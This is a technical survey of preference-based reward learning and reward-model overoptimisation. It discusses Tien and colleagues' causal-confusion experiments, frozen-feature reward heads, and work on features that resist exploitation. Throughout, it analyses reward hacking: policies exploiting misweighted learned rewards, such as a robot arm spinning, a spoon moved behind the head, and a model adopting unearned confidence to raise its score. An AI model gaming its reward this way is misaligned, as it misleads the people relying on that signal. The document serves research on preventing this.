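In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how reward learning can fail even with plenty of labels. They took a policy trained on the true reward, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 runs of varying quality. Comparing every run with every other gave 52,326 labelled pairs. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then trained a policy against it for a million steps without collecting more labels.

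The three tasks were moving a robot arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
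| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward is higher for the bad policy in every task, so policy training did maximise the learned reward, but that reward was wrong. The Reacher arm folded up and spun at high speed. In the feeding task, the learned reward increased as the signed distance between spoon and mouth decreased. In nearly every recorded run the spoon approached from in front, where signed distance works as well as absolute distance, but the trained policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

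More data didn't reliably help. On Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised held-out accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, while the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. On the feeding task, the same increase raised the success rate from 6% to 60%.

The spinning arm resembles the earlier example in which flattery outweighed correctness. Reacher's true reward depends on five of the reward model's 13 inputs. The other eight, which include the arm's angular velocities, are *distractors*. In the recorded runs, speed correlated slightly with reward, so the model learned a small positive weight for speed. Suppose that weight is 0.05 and speeds there stay below 4. Speed then adds at most 0.2 to the score of any recorded step and barely affects accuracy. But an arm spinning at 100 would earn 5 per step from speed alone.

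When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from the input, the Reacher policy improved drastically, and its performance fell almost linearly as they added the distractors back. They also compared a small reward network with a larger one by measuring each network's distance from the true reward, where zero means the two reward functions are equivalent. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the recorded runs (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that the policy visited in training (0.707 against 0.598).

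These results raise a concern about REED's loss, which Metcalf and colleagues didn't test on these tasks. Predicting an arm's next position requires its current angles and velocities, which are distractors in Reacher. A next-state loss would preserve them in the features and make them easy for a linear head to use, but the head would still learn the wrong weight on speed from the labels. Feature coverage would improve, but the policy might spin the arm just as fast.

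Leaving out relevant inputs can also cause failures. In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. On itch scratching, removing distractors and adding data both failed, but adding an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch worked. The reward model already had every number needed to compute this input, but it hadn't learned the combination from the comparisons. Next-state prediction might not learn it either, since none of the observed variables marks a successful scratch.

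Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies during policy training. One subtracted a penalty when a separate classifier detected that the policy had left the states in the labelled data. The classifier stayed frozen, the policy exploited it too, and performance got worse. The other added comparisons of the latest policy's runs over 50 rounds, which is much closer to REED's procedure. Held-out error stayed very low, but the policy remained poor. They call this a preliminary exploration. It may have failed because the reward model started from a large set of old comparisons, from which it had already learned the wrong rule. REED's reward model starts with few labels and gets them from the policy's own experience throughout.

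### Later work in control

Recent methods get the information that the comparisons lack from different sources. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) builds on Tien and colleagues' finding by asking people to give a reason with each preference. The reason acts as a direction in a feature space shared by trajectories and language, which gives the reward model evidence about which difference between the trajectories mattered. The researchers report significantly less causal confusion than with existing methods. *CLARIFY* (2025) includes the preference labels in a contrastive loss on whole trajectories, so the labels help determine which trajectories the features keep apart.

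Other researchers learn the features first and use labels only afterwards. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method for many users who each give few and noisy labels. The method trains one encoder on everyone's unlabelled trajectories, with an approach inspired by the self-predictive loss that REED adapted, then freezes the encoder and fits a small reward model to each cluster of users. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also starts from features learned without rewards, for training on a fixed dataset. *PrefO2O* (2026) transfers preferences from offline data to online training through a learned latent space. Its experiments include walker-walk and sweep-into, two of REED's tasks.

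### Differences between robots and language models

A robot's next state depends on physics, so a reward model can learn what an action does by predicting that state. When a language model writes a token, the next state is the same text with that token added, so predicting it teaches the reward model nothing. Only the next token, which is the policy's next action, is left to predict. REED, the method in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), deliberately keeps the next action out of the next state's encoding, because the reward would otherwise depend on the policy. Training a reward model to predict the text of policy samples would therefore teach it what the policy tends to write rather than what actions cause. The nearest equivalent to REED would involve a language model that runs code or uses tools,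 because the policy doesn't write the test results or error messages it gets back.

A learned model of the environment's dynamics can also reduce the experience an agent needs. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, used one to generate varied segments for comparison, which reduced the robot's risky trial and error. This is less useful for chat models, since policy samples are already easy to generate.

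REED also collected new labels as the policy changed, in batches of five up to a total of 50 comparisons, choosing pairs on which the reward networks disagreed. Most of the language-model methods covered so far reuse a fixed set of comparisons. REED's locomotion results are therefore evidence for better features combined with fresh labels. Metcalf and colleagues didn't report results for the next-state loss with labels from the initial policy alone.

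The reward networks were also small, with three hidden layers of 256 units on the locomotion and manipulation tasks, and were not pretrained on other data. Contrastive REED's lead over PEBBLE on the walker shrank from 0.41 with 50 labels to 0.16 with 500 and 0.05 with 1,000, which suggests that the loss mainly replaced labels the network would otherwise need to learn its features. A language reward model starts from a pretrained network that already has many of the features it needs, so the loss has less to add.

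The effect of the contrastive loss also depends on the policy algorithm. With PPO, the usual algorithm for language models, the loss still helped a lot on the quadruped, but on the walker and the cheetah it changed the score by between −0.12 and 0.08 with 50 to 500 labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to slow learning, which left the stored experience less varied. Policy samples from a language model late in training may have the same problem, because its responses tend to become more alike. A loss that only matches predictions to targets could then collapse, as it did in Meta-World.

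Tien and colleagues' finding about accuracy transfers more easily to language models, since it requires only a misleading correlation in the labelled data and a policy that can move beyond that data. Wu and Choudhury cite it as the motivation for their odd-one-out food task. The simplest remedy, deleting distractors from the input, doesn't transfer. A researcher can delete angular velocity from a robot's input, but every distractor in a written answer, such as length or tone, is part of the text the reward model has to read. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the features into those that should affect the reward and those that shouldn't. Tien and colleagues could list the distractors because they knew the formula for the true reward, but nobody has such a formula for the quality of an answer.

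## Reward heads on frozen features and what benchmark accuracy misses

Tien and colleagues' reward models had the inputs they needed on Reacher but still learned the wrong weights. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) isolated the weights in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* by freezing a pretrained model's features and varying only the comparisons used to train a linear reward head. Two of their heads had almost the same benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucination. The head that picked the most truthful captions from a policy's samples was trained on those samples, but it needed labels from automatic checkers.

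### A reward model trained on web pages

The work builds on a method for text by an overlapping group of researchers. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split mathematical web pages into an opening and a continuation, then trained the reward model to score the true continuation above continuations from other pages in the batch. For example, if the opening is a problem about finding the height of a room, the true continuation is the solution, while a continuation from another page might discuss how light travels. They used 11 million tokens and no preference labels.

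The best model, built on Qwen2.5 7B, scored 73.8 on RewardBench and 57.0 on its harder successor, RewardBench 2. Most RewardBench 2 questions offer four answers, so random guessing would score about 25. A three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65.6 and 36.2 on the two benchmarks. The web text raised the average RewardBench 2 score by up to 7.7 points, depending on the starting model.

Fan and colleagues then trained policies against the Qwen reward model with GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response by comparing it with others for the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of maths problems that two Llama policies solved. The baselines are the Skywork reward models, which were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

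| Reward model | MATH, 3B policy | GSM8K, 3B policy | MATH, 8B policy | GSM8K, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B, web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-text model was competitive with Skywork, but in places so was the untrained head, whose weights were random. On MATH with the smaller policy, the random head produced 86% of the web-text model's gain. Random weights should not favour correct mathematics, so much of that gain may have a simpler cause, such as the policy learning to finish its answers in a form the grader could parse. Training on web text added 0.7 to 2.1 points over the random head. All four differences were positive, but only one random head was tested.

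The problem was clearer in best-of-n sampling. Without a step that Fan and colleagues call reward centring, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at a small n and then fell below that of a randomly chosen response. With centring, accuracy rose with n and levelled off.

### A linear head on a frozen vision-language model

Li and colleagues moved this idea to Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read both images and text. They kept the whole model frozen and computed the score from the features of one layer, averaged over the tokens of the response:

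$$r(x,y) = w\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y} h_t$$

Here $x$ is the image and the question, and $h_t$ is the vector of activations at token $t$. With the two-billion-parameter model, training sets only the 2,048 numbers in $w$.

The chosen responses are captions that people wrote for images. Simple text edits turn them into rejected responses, for example by changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other edits shuffle the sentences or attach the end of another caption, and a small share of the rejected responses are whole captions of other images. One processor core can make 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds. The edits mostly keep the author, style and length the same, which wouldn't be so if a language model wrote the rejected captions.

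A reward head usually takes its input from the last layer, but Li and colleagues found that the best layer was four below the top in the 2B model, six below in the 4B model and 12 below in the 8B and 32B models. In the full 4B run, the best layer reached 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, a public set of response pairs, against 57.5% for the last layer. A likely reason is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token and lose some information about the content.

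But they chose the layer using labels from that same benchmark, which probably inflates the gap. On VL-RewardBench, which they didn't use to make any choices, the gap was 2.1 points overall and 7.4 points on the hallucination questions. The method needs some labelled pairs, but only to pick a layer.

The 32B head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, and roughly tied with GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench and its successor, MMRB2. On MMRB2, the frozen 32B model scored 64.6% when Li and colleagues asked it to judge the answers in words, compared with 59.9% for the head. The frozen model evidently already contained much of the knowledge needed to judge responses, and the head extracted part of it.

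Frozen features weren't always enough, though. Li and colleagues compared the edited captions with RLAIF-V, a curated set of AI-labelled preference pairs, using 15,000 pairs of each and the 2B model. Linear heads on frozen features reached about 58% on the five categories with edited captions and 54.4% with RLAIF-V. Fine-tuning the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs raised the 54.4% to 61.3%, so the model could learn something from those pairs that a linear head couldn't.

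### What the ideal score measures

The frozen setup makes it possible to work out what the comparisons teach. Let $P(a)$ be how often response $a$ occurs among the real responses and $Q(a)$ how often it occurs among the negatives. Training presents $a$ as the winner over an independently drawn $b$ at a rate of $P(a)Q(b)$, and $b$ as the winner at a rate of $P(b)Q(a)$. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of comparisons that $a$ wins:

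$$\sigma\big(\beta(r(a)-r(b))\big)=\frac{P(a)Q(b)}{P(a)Q(b)+P(b)Q(a)}$$

Solving this for every pair at once gives

$$r^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\bar q(y\mid x)}+C$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real responses, $\bar q$ is the distribution of negatives and $\beta$ is a scaling constant, set to 0.1. A response that is four times as common among the real captions as among the negatives scores 13.9 points more than one that is equally common in both. The ideal score is thus a *density ratio*. Like the pretraining loss that Dou and colleagues used for POLAR, it rewards whatever distinguishes the two sets, relevant or not.

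The formula only roughly describes the trained heads. A linear head can't represent every density ratio, and one comparison in eight is between a caption and its own edited copy, which breaks the assumption of independent draws. A caption of another image may also never occur as a real caption of this one, which would make the ratio zero.

Still, the formula shows why the choice of negatives matters. Suppose 90% of real captions are accurate, whatever their topic. If the negatives are captions of other images, 90% of them also describe their own images accurately. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, accuracy then cancels out of the ratio, and the score measures only whether the topic fits the image. If each negative is instead the same caption with its accuracy switched, the accurate version is the real caption in 90% of the pairs, and the ideal score gap at $\beta=1$ is $\log(0.9/0.1)$,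 or 2.2.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 2B model using only captions of other images as negatives. It reached 99% accuracy on its training task but 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, no better than the 56.3% it scored before fine-tuning. With a mixture of negatives that included edited captions, the model reached 58.2% on the benchmark.

Fan and colleagues' reward models improved even though the negatives were unrelated continuations, which should teach only relevance. Mathematics may suit this method because whether "the height is 16 feet" is correct depends on the question. A wrong answer fits its question less well, so a score for fit can also capture some correctness.

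### Why heads with equal accuracy can reward different things

For a linear head with an ordinary weight penalty $\lambda$, Li and colleagues derive the best weights exactly:

$$w^*=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^*\cdot\delta)\,\delta\big]$$

The head's weights are an average of the feature differences $\delta$ between chosen and rejected responses, in which pairs the head still gets wrong count more. The trained head therefore depends on label coverage, because different comparisons give different averages even when the features are identical. The researchers trained the heads with AdamW, which doesn't solve exactly this problem, so they also measured what the heads had learned.

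The comparisons leave the weight on length undetermined. About two-thirds of the edited captions are exactly as long as the originals, and most of the rest are shorter. But most comparisons pair a real caption with an edited caption of a different image, so their lengths differ by accident. The 2B head's scores fell as responses grew longer (correlation −0.57), while the 8B head's scores rose (correlation 0.44).

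Multimodal RewardBench has a safety category in which length largely determines the result. The 2B head scored 99.8% there and the 8B head 18.7%. This gave the 2B head the higher overall score, 70.8% to 65.9%, but the 8B head led 65.8% to 60.2% on the five categories that Li and colleagues consider informative.

To test the effect of the comparisons directly, they trained two 2B heads on separate quarters of the same kind of edited pairs. They chose the quarters using CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image. One head was trained on the edits that lowered CLIP's score most, and the other on edits that barely changed it. The table gives their accuracy.

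| Test | Edits CLIP detects | Edits CLIP misses |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 56.8% | 63.4% |

The hallucination gap is about 2.9 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The reasoning gap is 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance. At 4B, the same split gave a smaller hallucination gap of 4.4 points. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came after those tokens, so the split also separates early edits from late ones. Either way, a developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer one head over the other.

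Li and colleagues trained another head without preference labels by treating a human caption of each image as the chosen response and the policy's caption as the rejected one. This head scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. When it picked among the policy's own captions, 41% to 43% of its picks mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, compared with 37% to 41% of random picks. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to tell a human author from a model. Models wrote both responses in each benchmark pair, and the worse response tended to show more signs of human authorship.

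A reward model could also score well on a preference benchmark by recognising which generator produced each output. *IsoVRBench* (2026), which covers reward models for generated video, reports that the identities of the two video generators alone predict 74% to 78% of the labels in preference benchmarks. One reward model in that work, trained without human preference labels, trailed a model trained on human preferences on three such benchmarks but beat it by 3.8 points on VBench-2.0.

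### Picking one response from 16

Li and colleagues also used best-of-n to test how well the heads choose among one policy's responses. They drew 16 candidates for each of 2,500 prompts, once from a 2B policy and once from an 8B policy. The prompts were two sets of 500 requests to caption photographs from the COCO dataset, 500 questions each from the visual benchmarks MathVista and MMMU, and 500 hard questions that the language model Claude wrote about COCO photographs.

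They compared the heads with selectors that need no training, including a random pick, a majority vote among the 16 answers, and the candidate to which an untrained 2B model assigns the highest probability. *Greedy* decoding takes the most likely token at each step and gives a single response, with no selection. The table gives accuracy on the hard questions. The best possible selector picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

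| Selector | 2B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no selection | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| Random pick | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Untrained model's probability | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| 2B head | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B head | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Best possible | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The heads beat the majority vote by a wide margin only with the 8B policy, whose most common answer was wrong on 32% of prompts. With that policy, the 2B head's lead over the untrained model's probability was small enough to be due to chance. The 2B head also beat the 8B head on this policy's answers, although the 8B head did better on the five benchmark categories. On MathVista and MMMU, the majority vote was 1.4 to 3.8 points better than the head.

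The heads didn't help on captions, where voting isn't possible. Captions were scored with CHAIR, here the percentage that mention at least one object absent from the photograph. Li and colleagues describe the heads trained on edits as level with greedy decoding, but the 8B head scored 1.2 to 3.4 points worse in all four combinations of policy and prompt set.

They traced part of this failure by adding flawed copies of captions to the candidates. Every selector ranked a caption above a copy containing one error at least 93% of the time, so the heads had learned the task they trained on. But the score difference was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the ordinary spread of scores among the 16 candidates, so other differences between real captions could easily outweigh one false detail.

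### Labels from automatic checkers

Li and colleagues trained the next head on the policy's own candidates. For each prompt, they paired a candidate that passed an automatic check with one that failed. The check was CHAIR for captions and an exact match with the known answer for questions. This gave 3,462 pairs, about 70% of them from questions. The next table compares the CHAIR results, where lower is better.

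| Prompts and policy | Greedy | 8B head, edits | 2B head, checked pairs | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| First set, 8B | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Second set, 2B | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Second set, 8B | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

The checked pairs cut hallucination by an average of 5.1 points compared with greedy decoding (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), closing about 17% of the gap to the best possible selection. A head trained without pairs from the second prompt set still cut hallucination there by 4.1 points, though that set was also a captioning task on the same kind of photograph.

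This head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, against 67.9% for the head trained on edits. Although it chose captions with fewer invented objects, it was worse at judging other models' hallucinations, scoring 68.8% on those questions against the earlier head's 76.9%. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that it scored lower on every reward benchmark, but their results are more mixed. It scored 53.9% on MMRB2's reasoning questions, slightly above the earlier head's 53.3%. At 4B, continuing to train the edit-trained head on checked pairs raised its VL-RewardBench accuracy from 68.0% to 69.0%.

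*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models that score each step of a solution, using no step labels or verified answers. The models located wrong steps imperfectly but were still competitive with supervised models as verifiers and as rewards.

As a control, Li and colleagues trained another 2B head with the policy's own captions as the chosen responses and edited copies of them as the rejected ones. This is self-supervised learning on policy samples with frozen features. The head scored 68.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as the head trained on edited human captions, and it was no better than greedy or random selection in any captioning test. Training on the policy's text alone didn't improve selection, but adding the checkers' information about which candidates were right did.

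The checkers also depend on human judgement. CHAIR relies on people's lists of the objects in COCO's photographs, and the question checker needs an answer key. Developers can easily apply both to new samples, but most open-ended requests have no such check. CHAIR also supplied both the training labels and the test measure. The captions might avoid absent objects by saying less, or they might contain more errors of kinds that CHAIR doesn't count. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a general gain in factual accuracy.

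The same experiment on generated pictures used an object detector as the checker. On 160 difficult prompts, a random pick from 12 images passed the check 76.5% of the time. Picking with an 8B head trained on 3,000 checked pairs raised that rate by 5.4 points, while picking with the 2B head trained on caption edits lowered it by 6.5. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 10.3 points, so the gain could be very small.

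Training a policy gave weaker evidence than selecting among a policy's outputs. Li and colleagues ran one round of DPO on the 2B policy, separately with three sets of pairs, and measured hallucination in its greedy captions. CHAIR fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with checked pairs, 39.0% with pairs picked by the 8B head, and 41.2% with pairs in random order, so the checkers' labels did no better than random labels on this measure. Checked pairs did best on the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image, which was 8.3% before training, 7.3% with checked pairs and 8.2% with random pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that they have yet to show that the choice of pairs affects the trained policy.

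Li and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning against any of the heads. Best-of-16 is a mild form of optimisation, because it moves the response distribution by at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8, in KL divergence from the original policy and chooses only among responses the policy already writes. Longer optimisation could also expose gaps in what the frozen features cover, which retraining the head can't repair. The study tested two families of vision-language models, with one round of retraining and a single random seed for the selection tests, so the results may not carry over to text-only reward models.

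## Does better coverage make a reward model harder to exploit?

Features that represent the policy's new responses more fully don't by themselves make a reward model harder to exploit, because the score also depends on the reward head's weights, and unlabelled responses can't show whether a weight should be positive or negative. Better features can still help if developers also collect some new labels or penalise unfamiliar responses. The seven cases provide little direct evidence either way.

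| Method | Unlabelled data from the current policy? | What the loss does | Accuracy on policy samples? | Gold reward under optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLP-UML | Yes, from one earlier policy | Pulls together two responses to one prompt, pushes apart responses to different prompts | Before retraining only | No, final win rate only |
| MetaRM | Yes, in every round | Pushes apart the scores of responses to one prompt | No | Win rate after each round |
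| DIAL | In one PPO test | Pulls labelled and unlabelled responses together | On fixed target sets | Yes, in that PPO test |
| GRM and GRAM | No, mostly text from the labelled pairs | Predicts text, without matching responses | On fixed test sets | Yes, with another reward model as judge |
| POLAR | No, from 184 other models | Pulls together responses by one model, pushes apart those by different models | On fixed test sets | No, final benchmarks only |
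| REED | Yes, all the agent's experience | Pulls the predicted next state towards the true one, and in one version pushes other states away | True return instead | Yes, the true reward |
| Frozen-feature heads | In some versions | Pushes real captions above edited ones | Share of correct picks among 16 | At n = 16 only |

Only the DIAL and REED experiments trained the reward model on the policy's output as the policy changed and also tracked gold reward throughout optimisation. The DIAL experiment was small, and the REED experiments also used newly collected labels.

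The argument for adapting features to the policy depends on four premises:

1. Overoptimization comes from errors on responses that differ from the labelled ones.
2. Those errors come from features that represent the new responses poorly.
3. Self-supervised training on the new responses repairs the features.
4. A reward model with fewer errors on average is harder to exploit.

### Do errors on shifted responses cause overoptimization?

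The standard mathematical description of overoptimization dates from 2022. Gao and colleagues defined the distance $d$ that a policy has moved as the square root of its KL divergence from the SFT model. Gold reward then followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

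Here $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples, and the peak gold reward is 1.25. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

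Part of the shortfall in gold reward can occur without distribution shift. If the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, optimisation partly selects for noise. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, gold reward rises on average by half as much as the score. Because it still rises, this kind of noise can't explain why gold reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to failures outside the training distribution, but this is an interpretation of the curves, and noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall.

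Gold reward also fell under best-of-n sampling, which only returns responses the SFT model already writes. The shift can therefore come from optimisation making rare responses common, without producing new kinds of text.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the role of distribution shift by correcting for it. In a small example, the policy chose a point on a plane where the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a tiny network. As the policy moved, the reward model became less accurate, and the policy's true reward stopped improving and then fell. Reweighting the original comparisons towards the policy's current choices made the reward model accurate again near those choices. After three rounds, the policy was close to optimal.

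They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With a one-billion-parameter policy and three random seeds, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with PPO and 73.6% with their method. The method changes several things at once, so they also tested its parts separately, with a single seed.

| Run | Win rate |
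|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with its estimate of expected reward reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, although the reward model in that run never changed. The full two-stage method was only 1.1 points better. Weakening the ordinary penalty didn't match the full method, so moving the reference has some effect that a smaller penalty doesn't reproduce.

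The reweighting was also very mild. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised each likelihood ratio to the power 0.001. A labelled pair that is a million times likelier under the current policy than under the SFT model then gets a weight of 1.014, and one that is a million times less likely gets 0.986. They tried exponents up to 0.03 and saw no consistent trend. The retrained reward model may therefore be nearly the same as one retrained with equal weights. Switching to a second reward model with somewhat different mistakes could also help, because the policy can no longer exploit the first one's mistakes. A reward model retrained with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the ablations don't include one.

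Distribution shift is still the most plausible cause of falling gold reward. The toy example shows this directly, and the language model results are compatible with it. Those results are weaker evidence that the policy improved because the reward model became accurate on the new responses.

### Do the errors come from poor features?

A reward model can represent a difference perfectly and still reward it wrongly. Suppose it has two features, helpfulness and confident tone, and the labelled pairs differ only in helpfulness. Training sets the helpfulness weight correctly but leaves the tone weight at its initial value of 0.3. People dislike unearned confidence, so the true weight is −0.5. A policy that makes its tone more confident, raising that feature by 4, gains 1.2 in reward model score and loses 2.0 in gold reward.

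How far the policy shifts its tone depends on the KL penalty. If tone is normally distributed among SFT responses with a standard deviation of 1, shifting its average by $m$ gives a KL divergence of $m^2/2$. With an effective weight $w$ on tone and a penalty of 0.075, the best shift is $w/0.075$, which is 4 for the initial weight. The next table shows what happens when further training changes the tone feature but not the reward head, and when labels correct the weight.

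| Change | Effective weight | Shift in tone | Gain in score | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| Separating responses by tone (feature doubles) | 0.6 | 8 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Partly merging them (feature halves) | 0.15 | 2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Fully merging them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels correct the weight | −0.5 | −6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Separating responses by tone makes the exploit worse, because the policy gets more reward for the same habit and takes it further. Merging them reduces the damage. But if people had liked confidence, with a true weight of 0.5, the unchanged reward model would have produced a gain of 2.0, which full merging would have lost. Full merging also prevents later labels from correcting the weight.

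Better encoding can strengthen or weaken the exploit. If the original features registered tone only faintly, a more faithful encoding strengthens it, as separation does. If tone had leaked into the helpfulness feature, adding 0.2 to tone's effective weight, an encoding that keeps the two apart would reduce that weight from 0.5 to 0.3. This would weaken the exploit, but the weight would still have the wrong sign. Retraining could flip the feature's sign by accident, but the unlabelled responses don't show which sign is correct.

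A few labels can determine the sign of the weight on confident tone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the less confident of two answers 62% of the time when the answers differ by one unit in tone. About 70 such comparisons would put the estimated weight two standard errors below zero. If the answers differ by two units, about 20 would be enough.

Real reward models also fail in this way. In the Reacher experiment, the reward model had every input it needed, but a wrong weight made the arm spin. Heads trained on the same frozen features but different comparisons learned to reward different things. Poor features cause some errors too. When the food was hidden from the reward model in the feeding task, no choice of weights could have penalised spilling it. Developers can't tell which kind of failure they have without labels on the policy's responses.

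Aouad and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence about the role of labels. Their bound on the policy's gain depends on the KL budget $K$ as well as the number of comparisons $M$:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold reward and $p$ is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model. With 10,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, this happens above a KL divergence of about 9.9.

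A test of the predicted growth used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. It measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each smaller model, using up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest reward models, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this maximum, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the maximum by only 37%.

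The fit is less decisive than it looks, because a curve in $\log M$ did almost as well (99.0%) and each curve had two fitted parameters. The experiments also involved no policy training. They are consistent with the view that labels limit performance, but they don't rule out a benefit from better features, because the researchers didn't vary the reward models' features while holding model size fixed.

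### Does self-supervision repair the features?

Ackermann and colleagues came closest to testing Lang and colleagues' framework independently. They found no public code, so they wrote their own implementation of RLP-SPG, the variant that builds synthetic comparisons from policy samples. It beat PPO in only one of four settings. On summaries, it reached 57.1% against PPO's 62.9% with the one-billion-parameter policy, and 72.8% against 80.5% with a Qwen policy. On short chatbot answers, it reached 23.6% against PPO's 21.3% with the one-billion-parameter policy, and 60.8% against 66.1% with the Qwen policy. RLP-SPG has no multi-view loss, so the result doesn't refute RLP-UML, but it shows that retraining the reward model on policy samples can make the resulting policy worse.

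The best-documented case of features that resist optimisation involves no policy samples, and the training removes information from the features. *InfoRM* describes a reward model that encodes each response as a normal distribution, as RLP-UML does, but a small network then scores a draw from it. Training combines the Bradley–Terry loss with a charge for the information the encoding carries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y_c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y_r)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big)$$

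A coordinate with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\varsigma$ adds a penalty of $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\varsigma^2-1-\log\varsigma^2)$, which is 0.5 when the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the coordinate doesn't help to rank the labelled pairs, training moves its mean to zero and the penalty disappears. In the example of confident tone, suppose that tone varies from prompt to prompt but never within a labelled pair. Encoding tone then adds to the penalty without helping to rank the pairs, so training removes tone from the representation. This is the fully merged row of the table, and what gets merged depends on the labels.

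The InfoRM paper tested this by using a gold reward model with seven billion parameters to label pairs of SFT responses, with a quarter of the labels flipped in one version of the data. It trained reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on these pairs and then ran PPO. With the ordinary reward model, gold reward fell late in training while the model's own score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, with or without the flipped labels. InfoRM also held up better when the prompts for policy training came from a different dataset. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model helped at first, but penalties above 0.001 reduced the final gold reward, and InfoRM did better at every plotted setting.

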